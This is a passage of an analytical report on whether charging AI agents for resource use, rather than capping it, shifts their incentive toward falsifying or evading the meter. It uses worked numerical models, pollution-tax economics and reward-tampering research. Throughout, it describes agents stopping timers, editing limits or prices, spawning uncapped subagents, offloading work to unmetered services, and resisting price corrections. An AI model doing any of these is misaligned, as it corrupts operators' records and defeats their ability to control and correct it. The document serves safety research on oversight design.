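# Whether pricing an AI agent's resource use moves its search for slack to the meter

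## Resource caps, resource penalties and the meter

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps and chooses its own actions, such as running code, calling other programs, looking things up and sometimes spending money. How much processor time or money it uses depends largely on those choices, so the people who run agents look for ways to keep the amount down. They can set a limit, or they can make consumption count against the agent's score. They do this partly to reduce bills and partly for safety. Computing power and money are useful for almost any goal, and some writers on AI risk have hoped that a shortage of them, or a penalty for using them, would keep a capable agent modest in what it attempts.

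Suppose an agent plans delivery routes for a fleet of vans by searching through possible schedules, and a longer search finds a cheaper schedule. The first hour of computing saves 40 dollars of fuel, the second 20, the third 10, the fourth 5 and the fifth 1. After five hours the agent has the best possible schedule, so more computing saves nothing.

The operator can put this agent under a *hard cap*, a limit on resource use that stops the agent or voids its result when reached. With a three-hour cap, the agent delivers a schedule worth 70 dollars. A fourth hour would have added 5 dollars, which is the cap's *shadow price*, the value to the agent of one more unit of the capped resource. An eight-hour cap would not bind because the agent has no use for a sixth hour, so its shadow price would be zero.

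The operator can instead impose a *priced penalty*, a charge per unit of resource that is subtracted from the agent's objective or from the reward its developers use to train it. At 6 dollars an hour, the agent computes for three hours and stops, because a fourth hour would bring in 5 dollars and cost 6. With these numbers, the charge leads to the same three hours as the cap.

The *meter* is whatever produces the number on which a cap or penalty acts. It may be a timer, a counter of tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes), or the agent's own report. The number it produces is the *reading*, which can differ from real consumption. A *metered cap* is one that a reading triggers, such as a timeout. Docker's *Budget*, a documentation page for a tool that runs agents, describes a current example: the user sets ceilings on money, tokens or working time, and a run that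 crosses one stops with a message naming the limit. An *allocated cap* holds because nobody supplies more of the resource. A machine with 16 gigabytes of memory can't provide a seventeenth, whatever its memory monitor shows. Penalties have no allocated version, because calculating a charge requires a reading to multiply by the price.

*Slack* is room to use more of a resource than the designer of the cap or penalty intended, and *slack-seeking* is acting to gain it. An agent can gain slack by *tampering*, which means changing the meter or its input so that the reading falls while real consumption does not. It can also use *displacement*, which means moving consumption to a resource or channel that the meter does not count.

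### The argument against caps

Suppose an agent compares possible plans by how much each would add to its goal. The three-hour cap keeps it from gaining 5 dollars of value in the fourth hour and 1 dollar in the fifth, so any action that frees those hours is worth up to 6 dollars to the agent, minus the dollar value of the effort and risk involved. Such actions usually exist. The agent could ask for a higher limit, edit the configuration file that holds the limit, start a second process that the timer does not cover, or kill the timer. A planner with a wide enough range of actions will find some of these and rank them with all the others. If the effort and risk of one of them come to less than 6 dollars, it ranks above stopping.

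The argument requires a positive shadow price and an agent that can model the cap and has access to it. The agent doesn't have to be hostile to the operator or have a special interest in computing. An agent with no representation of the cap runs out of time and fails. That failure is harmless in itself, but the operator still has no schedule and so has a motive to raise the limit by hand.

The general form of this reasoning goes back at least to a 2008 lecture by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He argued that if a change would serve an intelligent system's goals, the system "will treat any barriers as problems to solve". He was referring to operating-system protections meant to keep a system from rewriting its own code, not to limits on computing. But he also counted space, time, free energy and matter among the resources that help with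 almost every goal, and a resource cap is a barrier to getting them.

Stuart Armstrong's post *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) applies the point directly to computing. It considers an AI told to achieve some result using only a fixed number of computer cycles. The AI can comply by building a second agent with the same goal and no limit on cycles, provided that building it fits within the limit. Armstrong says the same of limits on energy, and a follow-up, *Tackling the subagent problem*, adds limits on negentropy, roughly the usable order that any physical process draws on. Omohundro's system gets past a barrier outside it, whereas Armstrong's AI obeys a limit written into its own goal. This is displacement, because the consumption has moved to an agent that the limit does not cover. Armstrong also sees no clear line between a subagent and a corporation, an employee, or a thousand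 pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages, so a rule against subagents is hard to write.

Some writers draw a design rule from arguments of this kind. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, holds that operators should never run a computation that searches for a way to outwit them, even if they expect the search to find nothing. On this view, barriers are still worth having, like the containment shell around a nuclear reactor, but the plan should not depend on them. A compute cap used as the main control over a capable planner breaks this rule.

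One defense of caps is to choose tasks where the cap stops binding. *The advantage of not being open-ended*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends giving each task a finite budget of a resource such as time, together with completion criteria that the computer can always check. If the delivery agent needs only a schedule under a stated cost and finds one in two hours, it gains nothing from a further hour, so the obstacle argument does not apply.

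The reply works where the check is certain, as in a puzzle, but less well in the real world. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI whose only task is to paint one car pink and which gains nothing from painting a second. It can still go on consuming resources, because it ranks a 0.9999 probability that one car is pink above a probability of 0.999. In this report's terms, its shadow price becomes very small but never reaches zero.

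### The argument for penalties

A charge makes the agent weigh each improvement against the computing it takes. At any noticeable price, the step from 0.999 to 0.9999 is not worth taking. The delivery agent may compute for four hours or for forty, but it stops after three because the fourth would cost more than it gains. It would gain nothing from permission to use more, since it already has that permission. The argument against caps depends on the agent gaining from such permission, so it does not apply to a charge.

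*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* adds that thinking also uses compute. An agent that aims both to finish a task and to use little compute has to weigh the benefit of searching for a better plan against the compute the search would use, so it may settle for an ordinary plan while still maximizing its objective. Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues (2013), in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, reach a similar design from engineering concerns, since an agent in the real world has to account for the resources it uses while it reasons and acts.

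Another LessWrong post, *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, gives the clearest recommendation of a penalty over a cap. It considers slower processors and less memory, but objects that nobody knows how much computing power a task needs, or at what point "above human level" becomes dangerous. An operator could run the AI repeatedly with a little more power each time. The post instead proposes adding a penalty on computing power to the AI's utility function, the formula by which it ranks outcomes, so that the AI finds the smallest sufficient amount itself. An unconditional penalty would reward doing nothing, so the penalty depends on success. The AI minimizes the time it takes to reach a plan with a 90% chance of working, as judged by a separate predictor.

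*Laziness in AI* proposes "harsh utility penalties for doing hard work", arguing that lazy people do not try to take over the world. In its example, half of the AI's utility depends on keeping its work below a threshold for the next hour, half of the remainder on the hour after that, and so on. This is a hybrid of a penalty and a cap. Work below the threshold carries no penalty, and the threshold can limit work as a cap does, but crossing it reduces the AI's utility instead of stopping the AI.

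One post prefers penalties because the right amount for a cap is unknown, and the other because of concerns about ambition. Neither argues that caps turn into obstacles. Omohundro did make that argument, and he thought it also applied to a penalty inside the system. He imagined giving a system a revulsion against changing its own code. In the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2008) listed ways the system might get the benefit without the revulsion, by building improved copies of itself or hiring outside agencies to do the work.

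### The charge falls on a reading

Omohundro's doubt also applies to a charge on computing. The delivery agent's objective includes a charge of 6 dollars times the reading on a timer, which the agent can lower by finding a faster algorithm or by slowing the timer. Omohundro gave an example of the same problem with a reward instead of a charge. If a chess robot records its wins in a register and its utility function is to make that register as large as possible, it can increment the register without playing chess. He thought the remedy was to state the goal in terms of the world instead of the register, which for resources would mean penalizing actual consumption.

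If the agent could stop the timer, it would compute for all five hours and deliver a schedule worth 76 dollars. Under the three-hour cap, that is 6 dollars more than the 70 it would earn by behaving honestly. Under the charge, honest behaviour earns 70 dollars minus a bill of 18, or 52, so stopping the timer gains the agent 24 dollars. The additional 18 dollars comes from avoiding the bill. The charge therefore removes the agent's reason to want permission for more hours, but gives it a reason to keep the first three hours from being recorded.

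The charge also changes when an agent gains from a false timer reading. An agent that finishes in two hours, within its cap, gains nothing by making the timer show one. Under the charge, it saves ten cents for every minute it takes off the reading, down to zero. Arbital makes the related point that an AI that drives a measure of its impact on the world as low as possible tends to break the measure if the measure has even a subtle flaw.

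Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the difficulty in general terms and illustrates it with penalties. An AI whose goal is human happiness plans to administer heroin. Its programmers add a 100-unit utility penalty for doing so, and the AI turns to cocaine, then to an unlisted drug, then to paying humans to administer the drugs. Each time, the next-best plan is the one most similar to the old plan among those the penalty does not cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* also treats the problem as similar whether designers add a constraint or modify the reward.

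The parallel with a resource price is imperfect. The 100-unit penalty for heroin is meant to work as a ban, whereas the operator expects the agent to pay 6 dollars an hour. A moderate charge therefore gives the agent less reason to evade it. But the agent can still gain by using hours the meter misses, because an uncounted hour costs less than a counted one at any price above zero. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* acknowledges that an AI might exploit a gap of this kind by submitting, as its plan, a slightly altered copy of its own source code without the resource constraint.

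An agent under either instrument has five kinds of response open to it.

| Response | What the delivery agent does | Reading | Real consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real saving | Finds a faster algorithm and gets the same schedule in two hours | Falls | Falls |
| Worse output | Stops after one hour and delivers a poorer schedule | Falls | Falls |
| Displacement | Sends the search to an outside service that the timer does not cover | Falls | Moves elsewhere, and may grow |
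| Tampering | Slows the clock that the timer relies on | Falls | Stays the same or grows |
| Changing the cap or the price | Edits the limit from 3 hours to 30, or the price from 6 dollars to 0 | Stays accurate | Grows |

A price sets how much quality an hour is worth, so a worse output is often what the operator asked for. It becomes a fault when the price is too high, or when whoever judges the schedule cannot tell a good one from a bad one. People who favor penalties pay too little attention to the last row. Under a penalty, the agent has no limit to raise, but it gains from a lower price, so the argument against caps also applies to penalties, with the price as the obstacle.

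Which response an agent chooses depends on how much effort each one takes. If the timer writes to a file that the agent can edit, the agent can tamper with it in a second, whereas finding a better algorithm takes an afternoon. Tampering doesn't help against an allocated memory cap, because a false reading creates no memory, but the agent can still move work to another machine.

### Selection in training and planning

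The discussion so far has assumed an agent that plans, but a penalty can also affect an agent that doesn't. In reinforcement learning, developers let an agent attempt a task many times, compute a reward for each attempt, and adjust the agent so that better-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. A penalty subtracted from that reward shapes the agent's behaviour even if the agent has no information that the penalty exists. Suppose that in a few attempts the delivery agent happens to pass part of its search to a mapping service whose computing the timer doesn't count. Those attempts score higher, so training makes the agent use the service more often. A hard cap also shapes behaviour if attempts that exceed it score nothing, because training then favours the attempts that finish in time and any that got round the timer.

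Arbital's preconditions for the nearest-unblocked problem allow for this. They are that the AI chooses actions by their consequences "or is conducting some other search", that the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring strategies, unlike tic-tac-toe, and that the designer cannot fully specify what is good in it. Training is a search of this sort, though it is more limited than planning because it can reinforce only what some attempt has stumbled on. An agent that plans with the charge as part of its goal can work out that stopping the timer would reduce the charge, and can do so at the first opportunity without ever having done anything like it before.

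Training an agent under a resource penalty does not reliably give it the goal of using few resources. A commenter on *Laziness in AI* objects that the proposal leaves the inner alignment problem unsolved, meaning the problem of whether the goal an agent acquires in training matches the one its developers rewarded. An agent trained under a penalty might learn a habit of short searches, the aim of consuming little, or the aim of a low reading. While the timer is accurate and out of the agent's reach, its behaviour will look much the same in all three cases. If the agent gains write access to the timer, only the aim of a low reading gives it a reason to change what the timer shows.

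## Polluting firms that report their own emissions

Economists have studied a closely related problem since the 1970s. A government that taxes a factory's waste can seldom monitor all of it, so it taxes the amount the factory reports and sends an inspector occasionally. The factory can lower its tax bill by producing less waste or by under-reporting it, which is like an AI agent tampering with the meter that measures its resource use.

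Harford (1978), in *Firm behavior under imperfectly enforceable pollution standards and taxes*, found that a firm can evade part of such a tax and still cut its real waste exactly as far as an honest firm would, so the tax need not fail where inspection is weak. If the same holds for an AI agent that pays for computing, the objection to penalties is much weaker. The agent would falsify its readings, but its real consumption would stay at the level induced by the operator's price.

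### Why evasion can leave the waste unchanged

To maximize its expected profit, the firm chooses how much waste to emit and how much to report. Each further ton of waste costs more to cut than the last. The firm pays a tax of t dollars on every reported ton. An inspector visits with probability a and finds the true amount. The firm then owes tax on all its waste plus a penalty for the hidden part, and the penalty per ton rises with the amount hidden.

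Sandmo (2002), in *Efficient Environmental Policy with Imperfect Compliance*, gives a compact derivation. Suppose the firm considers hiding one more ton that it would otherwise report. If no inspector comes, which has probability 1 − a, it saves t dollars. If one does come, it pays the tax after all, along with an additional penalty θ′(u), where u is the amount it hides. The firm keeps hiding tons until the expected saving equals the expected penalty:

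(1 − a)t = aθ′(u), which rearranges to t = a(t + θ′(u)).

The left-hand side of the rearranged equation is the cost of emitting another ton and reporting it, and the right-hand side is the expected cost of emitting it without reporting it. These are equal at the firm's best choice, so another ton of waste costs t dollars whether or not the firm reports it. The firm therefore cuts waste until the last ton costs t dollars to cut, just as an honest firm would. The inspection probability and the penalty determine how much the firm hides, but not how much it emits.

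Suppose a firm would emit 30 tons if it reported honestly under a tax of 10 dollars a ton. Inspectors come with probability 0.2, and a firm caught hiding u tons pays the tax it owes on them plus a penalty of 2u² dollars. The firm hides 10 tons and reports 20. If the government doubles the inspection probability to 0.4, the firm hides 3.75 tons and reports 26.25. It emits 30 tons in both cases, so the additional inspections make its report more accurate but don't reduce its emissions.

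Economists like a uniform pollution tax because every firm cleans up to the point where cutting the next ton costs the same, which makes the total reduction as cheap as possible, and because the government does not need to know any firm's costs. Sandmo showed that both advantages remain when firms evade the tax. Firms may disagree about the odds of an inspection, and some may fear risk more than others, but those differences affect what they report rather than how much they emit. Stranlund and Zhang (2008), in *Bankruptcy Risk and Imperfectly Enforced Emissions Taxes*, cite laboratory experiments with markets in emissions permits, where theory also predicts that real emissions do not depend on enforcement, and report that the experiments gave this prediction some support.

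### Limits on waste

Harford's 1978 paper reached a different result for pollution standards, which allow a firm a fixed amount of waste and fine it if an inspector finds more. Each ton above the standard costs the firm only the expected fine, which is the inspection probability times the amount that ton adds to the fine. The firm cuts waste until cutting another ton would cost more than the expected fine it saves. Under a standard, the inspection probability therefore affects how much waste the firm actually produces, so a government that inspects half as often gets more pollution.

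Even a tighter standard can either lower or raise a firm's emissions, depending on how the fine per ton changes with the size of the violation. If the fine per ton is higher for larger violations, tightening the standard makes each further ton more expensive and the firm emits less. If it is lower, as it might be when courts care little about the difference between a large breach and a very large one, further tons become cheaper and the firm emits more.

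Nine years later, *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford, 1987) traced the difference to what firms may report. The paper starts from the fact that firms sometimes report their own violations under American law. In its model, a firm always pays a fine on excess emissions it admits and risks a further penalty on any it conceals. If the fine on admitted excess is a constant amount per ton, the firm cuts its actual emissions until the marginal cost of cutting them equals that fine. The odds of inspection then don't affect how much the firm emits, and within limits neither does the level of the standard. A pollution tax is a special case of this fine, with the standard set at zero.

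So the tax works well because the firm can admit another ton and pay for it. A firm under a standard can have that option too. An agent under a hard cap cannot pay for more hours once it reaches the cap, so its position resembles that of the firm in the 1978 model of standards. The 1987 model also has a drawback that matters for AI. A higher fine on admitted excess reduces real pollution but tends to increase under-reporting, because the firm gains more from it.

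Macho-Stadler (2006), in *Environmental Regulation*, finds that a tax can lower emissions more than a standard can with the same inspection probability. Suppose inspection is weak, so that each firm reports the smallest amount it can without drawing a charge. A firm emitting 30 tons reports zero under a tax and hides all 30, but under a standard of 10 tons it reports 10 and hides 20. Penalties per ton rise with the amount hidden, so the next ton carries a smaller expected penalty under the standard, and the firm emits more. The difference disappears if the penalty per hidden ton is constant.

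### Where the result breaks down

Harford's result holds only if the firm reports some emissions. In the numerical example, if the inspection probability falls to 0.05, the firm would like to hide 47.5 tons, more than it emits, so it reports zero. The tax then no longer influences the firm at the margin, because it has no reported tons left to hide, and another ton of waste costs it only the expected penalty. At 30 tons that is 6.50 dollars instead of 10, so the firm emits more than 30. In this range, more inspection reduces the waste but leaves the report at zero, which, as Macho-Stadler emphasizes, is the reverse of Harford's result.

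Stranlund and Zhang consider it unlikely that a firm would report zero emissions, because a factory that claims to emit nothing reveals that its report is false. But an agent's reading of zero may go unnoticed if only a program that multiplies it by a price receives it.

The rule for choosing whom to inspect can also undo the result. Sandmo considers inspectors who react to suspiciously low reports, or to visible signs of pollution such as dead fish on a shore. If low reports attract inspectors, reporting another ton makes an inspection less likely, so emitting and reporting that ton costs the firm less than the tax, and the firm emits more than an honest one would. Inspections prompted by visible pollution have the opposite effect, leading the firm to emit less. The two effects cancel when the chance of detection depends only on the gap between real and reported emissions.

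A firm close to bankruptcy behaves differently because its owners can lose only what they have put into it. They therefore ignore outcomes in which the firm fails, including those in which a fine causes the failure. Stranlund and Zhang show that such a firm emits more when it evades the tax than when it complies, and that it hides more emissions than a solvent firm does.

### Taxes that firms have no reason to evade

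All of this assumes that the government sets a tax and accepts some evasion. Stranlund, Chávez and Villena (2009) question this assumption in *The optimal pricing of pollution when enforcement is costly*. They object to penalties that rise with each hidden ton, saying governments do not enforce emissions taxes that way. Poland, for example, fines firms a flat ten times the tax on sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides.

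If the expected penalty per hidden ton is constant, a firm reports all its waste when the tax per ton is no higher than that penalty, and none when the tax is higher. Suppose the tax is 10 dollars a ton and the expected penalty is 6. The firm reports no waste and cleans up until the next ton costs 6 dollars to cut. A 6-dollar tax would have led to the same amount of waste, but the firm would have reported it honestly. The only effects of the extra 4 dollars are false reports and violators to prosecute. Because prosecution costs money and collecting tax on reported waste costs little, Stranlund and colleagues conclude that the best policy sets the tax equal to the expected penalty, so that every firm complies.

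Their conclusion depends on prosecution being costly. They acknowledge that society would otherwise not care whether firms complied. They also allow an exception when signs such as smoke let inspectors focus on heavy polluters, because tolerating some evasion can then reduce the inspection needed. Stranlund (2010), in *Should We Impose Emissions Taxes That Firms Evade?*, adds exceptions for managers who dislike risk and for courts that are more likely to punish large violations, but still regards full compliance as the simpler policy in every case.

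For an operator of AI agents, the corresponding advice is to charge no more per unit of computing than it costs the agent to falsify the reading by one unit. Apart from prosecution costs, the operator has reason to prefer honest readings because false ones spoil its records, and an agent that gains from them in training may learn to falsify other things.

### A price and a cap on a meter that gives way by degrees

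The numbers in this example are this report's own. An agent that uses c units of computing gets a benefit of 20c − c². The next unit is worth 20 − 2c, so an unrestrained agent stops at 10 units, with a benefit of 100. The agent can lower the meter reading from c to c − m, but not below zero, and the effort and risk of doing so subtract m² from its benefit. The first bit of falsification takes almost no effort or risk and later bits take more, much as hiding tons of emissions does in Harford's model.

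With an accurate meter and a price of 8 per unit, the agent uses 6 units, because its marginal benefit, 20 − 2c, equals 8 when c is 6. A cap of 6 units results in the same use, with a shadow price of 8.

If the agent can tamper with the meter, each unit it takes off the reading saves it 8 under the price. The marginal cost of falsifying m units is 2m, so the agent stops at m = 4. The meter then shows 2, and the agent's bill falls from 48 to 16. Real use stays at 6 for Harford's reason, which is that another unit costs the agent 8 at the margin whether it pays for the unit or hides it.

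Under the cap, the agent has no bill to cut. It falsifies the reading to make room for more computing, and each falsified unit lets it use one more real unit. Each additional unit is worth less than the last and costs more to hide, so the agent stops at m = 2 and c = 8, where another unit is worth 4 and costs 4 to hide. The meter shows exactly 6. The priced agent therefore tampers twice as much as the capped one, but only the capped one consumes more than the operator intended. The price works better if the operator was worried about the electricity bill or what an agent could do with additional computing, while the cap works better if the concern was agents that falsify records.

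The operator could get the same outcome from a cap by setting it at 2. The agent would tamper by 4, use 6 units, and show a reading of 2, just as under the price. But to choose that cap, the operator would have to know how much falsification costs the agent. The operator can set a price of 8 without knowing this, as long as the reading stays above zero. If falsification cost twice as much, the price would still lead the agent to use 6 units, while the cap of 6 would lead it to use about 7.3.

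That condition fails at a price of 12. An honest agent would use 4 units. The tampering agent would want to hide 6 units, since 2m equals 12 when m is 6, but it doesn't use that many. The reading therefore falls to zero, and the price has no further effect. The agent keeps computing until the value of another unit equals the cost of hiding it. This happens at 5 units, all hidden, which is one more than the honest agent uses. Any price from 10 upward leads to the same 5 units, so an operator who saw a reading of zero, suspected tampering, and raised the price from 12 to 50 would not change the agent's use.

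The price's advantage also depends on the cost of falsification rising with the amount falsified. If every falsified unit costs a flat 5, an agent facing a price of 8 falsifies all its consumption and uses 7.5 units. It also uses 7.5 units under the cap of 6, so the price has no advantage, in line with Macho-Stadler's exception for constant penalties. The advice of Stranlund and colleagues applies directly here, because lowering the price from 8 to 5 leaves real use at 7.5 and removes the agent's reason to tamper.

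### A meter that the agent can only break outright

A factory can understate its emissions by 1 percent or by 50 percent. With software meters, a large understatement is often as easy as a small one. An agent that can write to the file holding a timer's value can enter zero as easily as it can subtract a minute. Suppose, then, that the agent must either leave the meter alone or break it completely for a fixed cost. A broken meter reads zero under the price and never reaches the limit under the cap, so in both cases the agent uses 10 units and gets the full benefit of 100.

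Under the price of 8, the honest agent has a benefit of 84 and a bill of 48, which leaves 36. Breaking the meter would gain it 64. Under the cap of 6, the honest agent has the same benefit and no bill, so breaking the meter would gain it only 16. In both cases, the agent gains 16 from using four more units of computing. The priced agent's other 48 is the bill it escapes, as with the delivery agent's timer. A meter that costs 30 to break is therefore worth breaking under the price but not under the cap, and when the priced agent breaks it, real use rises from 6 to 10. Harford's result does not rule out this increase, because hiding one more unit on a broken meter costs nothing.

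The cap loses this advantage if the task is worth more than the operator expected. Suppose the benefit of using c units is 40c − c², while the price stays at 8 and the cap at 6. An unrestrained agent now uses 20 units, for a benefit of 400. The capped agent gets 204 from its 6 units, so it would gain 196 by breaking the meter. The agent that pays the price buys 16 units, which bring 384 and cost 128. That leaves it 256, so it would gain 144 by breaking the meter. The gain is now larger under the cap because the cap holds the agent 14 units below its unrestrained use, while the price holds it only 4 below. The cap's shadow price has risen from 8 to 28.

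If the operator raised the price to 28 to hold this agent to 6 units as well, breaking the priced meter would be worth 364. When a cap and a price lead to the same honest consumption, the agent always gains more by escaping the price, and the difference is the bill it avoids. But operators often set a limit or a price before they know how valuable more computing will be. As that value grows, the gain from defeating a fixed cap rises faster than the gain from escaping a fixed price. With these numbers the two gains are equal when the first unit is worth about 34, and the obstacle argument against caps is strongest on tasks where it is worth more.

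The operator can reduce the priced agent's gain from breaking the meter, currently 64, without changing how much an honest agent uses. The charge limits use through the price of the next unit, and the agent would use the first few units even at that price. Suppose the operator charges 8 only for units above an allowance of 5. The honest agent still uses 6, because the price at that point has not changed, but its bill falls from 48 to 8. Breaking the meter is now worth 24. An allowance of 6 would lower that to 16, the same as for the cap. A larger allowance would increase the agent's use, so with 7 free units it would use all 7. The operator therefore needs a rough idea of what the agent will use, which is part of the knowledge that a price was supposed to make unnecessary.

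Less obviously, the allowance raises real use if the agent can falsify the meter gradually. Without it, the priced agent used 6 units and tampered until the reading was 2. With an allowance of 5, it has no reason to push the reading below 5, where it already pays nothing, so it uses 7.5 units and falsifies 2.5. This is the corner solution that Harford described in the 1987 paper, where a firm exceeds the standard and reports exactly the permitted amount. The agent behaves as it would under a cap of 5. An allowance of up to 2 would have left real use at 6, but it would have reduced the gain from breaking the meter outright only to 48.

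| Instrument | Real use, honest meter | Tampering by degrees | Resulting reading | Resulting real use | Gain from breaking the meter outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 64 |
| Cap of 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| Price of 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 84 |
| Price of 8 above an allowance of 5 | 6 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 24 |

An operator who thinks the agent can only slightly understate the reading should therefore prefer a moderate price with little or no allowance. If a broken meter is the more likely failure, the operator should prefer a cap that rarely binds or a price with a generous allowance.

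### Assumptions about firms that may not hold for AI agents

Pollution economics starts from a firm that cares about its profit. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that AI agents arguably lack the self-interest on which incentive schemes rely, and that the problem with them is often a lack of competence instead. The first point matters little for an agent that plans with a resource charge in its objective, whether or not its motive counts as self-interest. It matters more for agents that were only trained with a charge, because their aims are uncertain.

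Harford's firm also works out the most profitable misreport. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence on whether language models do this. In its experiment, models chose from a menu of reports, some truthful and some that suppressed or inflated information. When the menu listed each report's expected payoff, the models almost always followed the incentive, suppressing information under an audit rule that rewarded suppression and reporting truthfully under one that rewarded truth. When they had only a description of the rule and had to work out the payoffs themselves, they chose the truthful report much less often, even where it had the highest payoff. A model that can't work out when honesty has the highest payoff may also miss the best amount of tampering, so Harford's balancing at the margin is a doubtful description of it. However, the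 experiment tested a single choice from a menu, not behaviour that training has reinforced.

In the economic models, a firm responds to the expected penalty, so a 2 percent chance of a 1,000-dollar fine deters a risk-neutral firm as much as a 20 percent chance of a 100-dollar fine. In training, how often fines are imposed can also matter. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small language models trained by reinforcement learning, which earned reward from an imperfect scoring model. In a random share of attempts, an audit replaced that score with a more reliable one and subtracted a fine if the original score had exceeded it by more than a set margin. With the expected fine held constant, raising the audit probability from 2 to 20 percent improved the trained model's win rate with independent judges by about 4 percentage points, and rare audits with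 large fines were barely better than no audits.

This is evidence against carrying the expected penalty over from firms to training, but it is confounded. Each audit also supplied a more reliable score, so frequent audits improved the reward as well as punishing abuse of it. The experiment tested the quality of answers, not resource use. Still, an operator who audits a resource meter during training would probably replace false readings with true ones, and so could expect both effects. Wang and colleagues also found that random audits did as well, per audit, as audits aimed at suspicious attempts. Under the targeted rule, slightly more attempts than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered an audit, which may be an early sign of models learning to evade it. Random audits also suit Harford's result better, since it can fail when the chance of inspection depends on what the firm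 emits or reports.

Outside such experiments, there may be no audit. In the simplest arrangement, a program multiplies the meter reading by the price, and nobody checks the agent's actual consumption. This corresponds to an inspection probability of zero in Harford's model, where the firm reports no emissions and pollutes as if there were no tax. Only the effort of tampering then restrains the agent. The operator could inspect with a second meter that the agent can't reach and impose a fine that rises with the gap between the two readings. But the fine is a number in the agent's reward or objective, so an agent that can edit its score can delete the fine along with the charge. The fine may also be limited, as it is for a nearly bankrupt firm. If the worst an agent can receive is a score of zero for the task, an agent that expects to fail anyway has little to lose by tampering with the meter.

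Tampering costs are also harder to estimate for an agent than for a firm. Inspectors and courts publish their rules, and a firm can estimate its risks from experience. An operator often doesn't know what it would cost a particular agent to falsify a timer, and the agent may not be able to tell until it tries. Stranlund and colleagues advise setting the price no higher than that cost, but a more capable agent will make the operator's estimate obsolete. In the worked example, if falsifying the reading by any given amount comes to cost a quarter as much, an agent facing the price of 8 hides all its use, and its real use rises from 6 units to 8. Real use is higher under the cap of 6, at 9.2, but it rises more under the price, which had worked perfectly at the old tampering cost.

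A firm's gain from a false report is limited because its reported emissions, and therefore its tax bill, cannot fall below zero. The same limit applies when an agent is charged a fixed price per unit of metered resource use and the meter cannot read below zero. Some rewards for low resource use instead grow without bound as the reading approaches zero, so each further cut in the reading is worth more than the one before.

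## Whether the agent is charged for its consumption or for the reading

In every calculation so far, the operator multiplied a price by a meter reading. Suppose the agent's objective instead counts the hours it actually computes. Stopping the timer would then gain the agent nothing, because those hours would still count against it. An operator who could build such an agent would not need to arrange inspections or estimate what tampering costs.

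### Changing the price and changing the timer

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with a reward function from tampering with its input. A reward function is the program that turns information about the world into the number the agent maximizes, and an agent tampers with the input by giving that program false information. In one example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. The delivery agent tampers with its reward function if it edits the price from 6 dollars to 0, and with the input if it stops the timer.

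One remedy they examine for changes to the reward function, first proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, even if the plan would later change that function. The table applies this remedy to three plans of the delivery agent. As before, three hours of computing produce a schedule worth $70, and five hours produce one worth $76.

| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Value at today's price, using the reading | Value at today's price, using real hours |
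|---|---|---|---|
| Compute honestly for three hours | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Set the price to zero, then compute for five hours | 76 | 46 | 46 |
| Stop the timer, then compute for five hours | 76 | 76 | 46 |

An agent that maximizes the reward it will receive prefers cheating, by editing the price or stopping the timer, to honest work. Judging plans by today's price removes the gain from editing it, but stopping the timer still scores best as long as the objective refers to the timer's reading. If the objective refers to real hours instead, neither gain remains.

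One side effect of the remedy is that an agent that foresees how a new price would change its later decisions has a reason to protect the old price. In a small simulated world that Everitt and colleagues use, an agent starts with a mistaken reward for collecting rocks instead of diamonds, and it avoids the user who would correct the reward. The delivery agent might likewise block an operator who wants to raise the price from 6 dollars to 12. An agent designed to plan as if today's objective will govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the correction.

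Both designs also assume that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. If the operator's scheduling software reads the same price file to decide how many machines to hand out, the agent may edit the file to get more machines.

### Charging for what the agent believes it used

An agent never observes real hours directly, so an objective that refers to them needs some source of information about them. Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, and Everitt and colleagues work out when this succeeds. With this kind of reward, if the delivery agent stops the timer and computes for five hours, it still believes it computed for five hours, so its bill is still 30 dollars.

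The program that calculates the bill must correctly interpret the agent's beliefs about its consumption. Otherwise, the agent can lower its bill by entering a state of belief that the program misreads. Billing by beliefs also puts the meter inside the agent, where it may be harder to check than a timer. The agent must also have a reason to track its consumption. If it learns its beliefs by predicting future observations, it will represent consumption only if some observation might reveal it. An invoice for processor time would reveal it, but the agent might never observe any trace of using a free outside service.

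When both conditions hold, the agent may have a reason to keep its timer accurate. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent has less reason to falsify observations it needs for its own decisions. The delivery agent can plan routes without a timer, so if it is charged for the reading, it loses nothing by breaking the timer. But if it is charged for the hours it actually uses, it must keep track of them to stop at the right time, and a broken timer would make that harder.

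These results concern an agent that maximizes an objective its designers have specified. They do not show how to give a trained model that objective or how to specify a good one.

### What training can reward

Developers train a language model by rewarding its behaviour rather than writing down its goal. A reward for saving computing time has to be based on a timer's reading. If the timer is wrong in some attempts, the reward still depends on the reading, so training favours an agent that aims for a low reading over one that aims to use little computing time.

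In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained models in a related situation do what users and developers want or what they believe the grader (the automated process that scores their work) rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose, in a coding task, between completing the task and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

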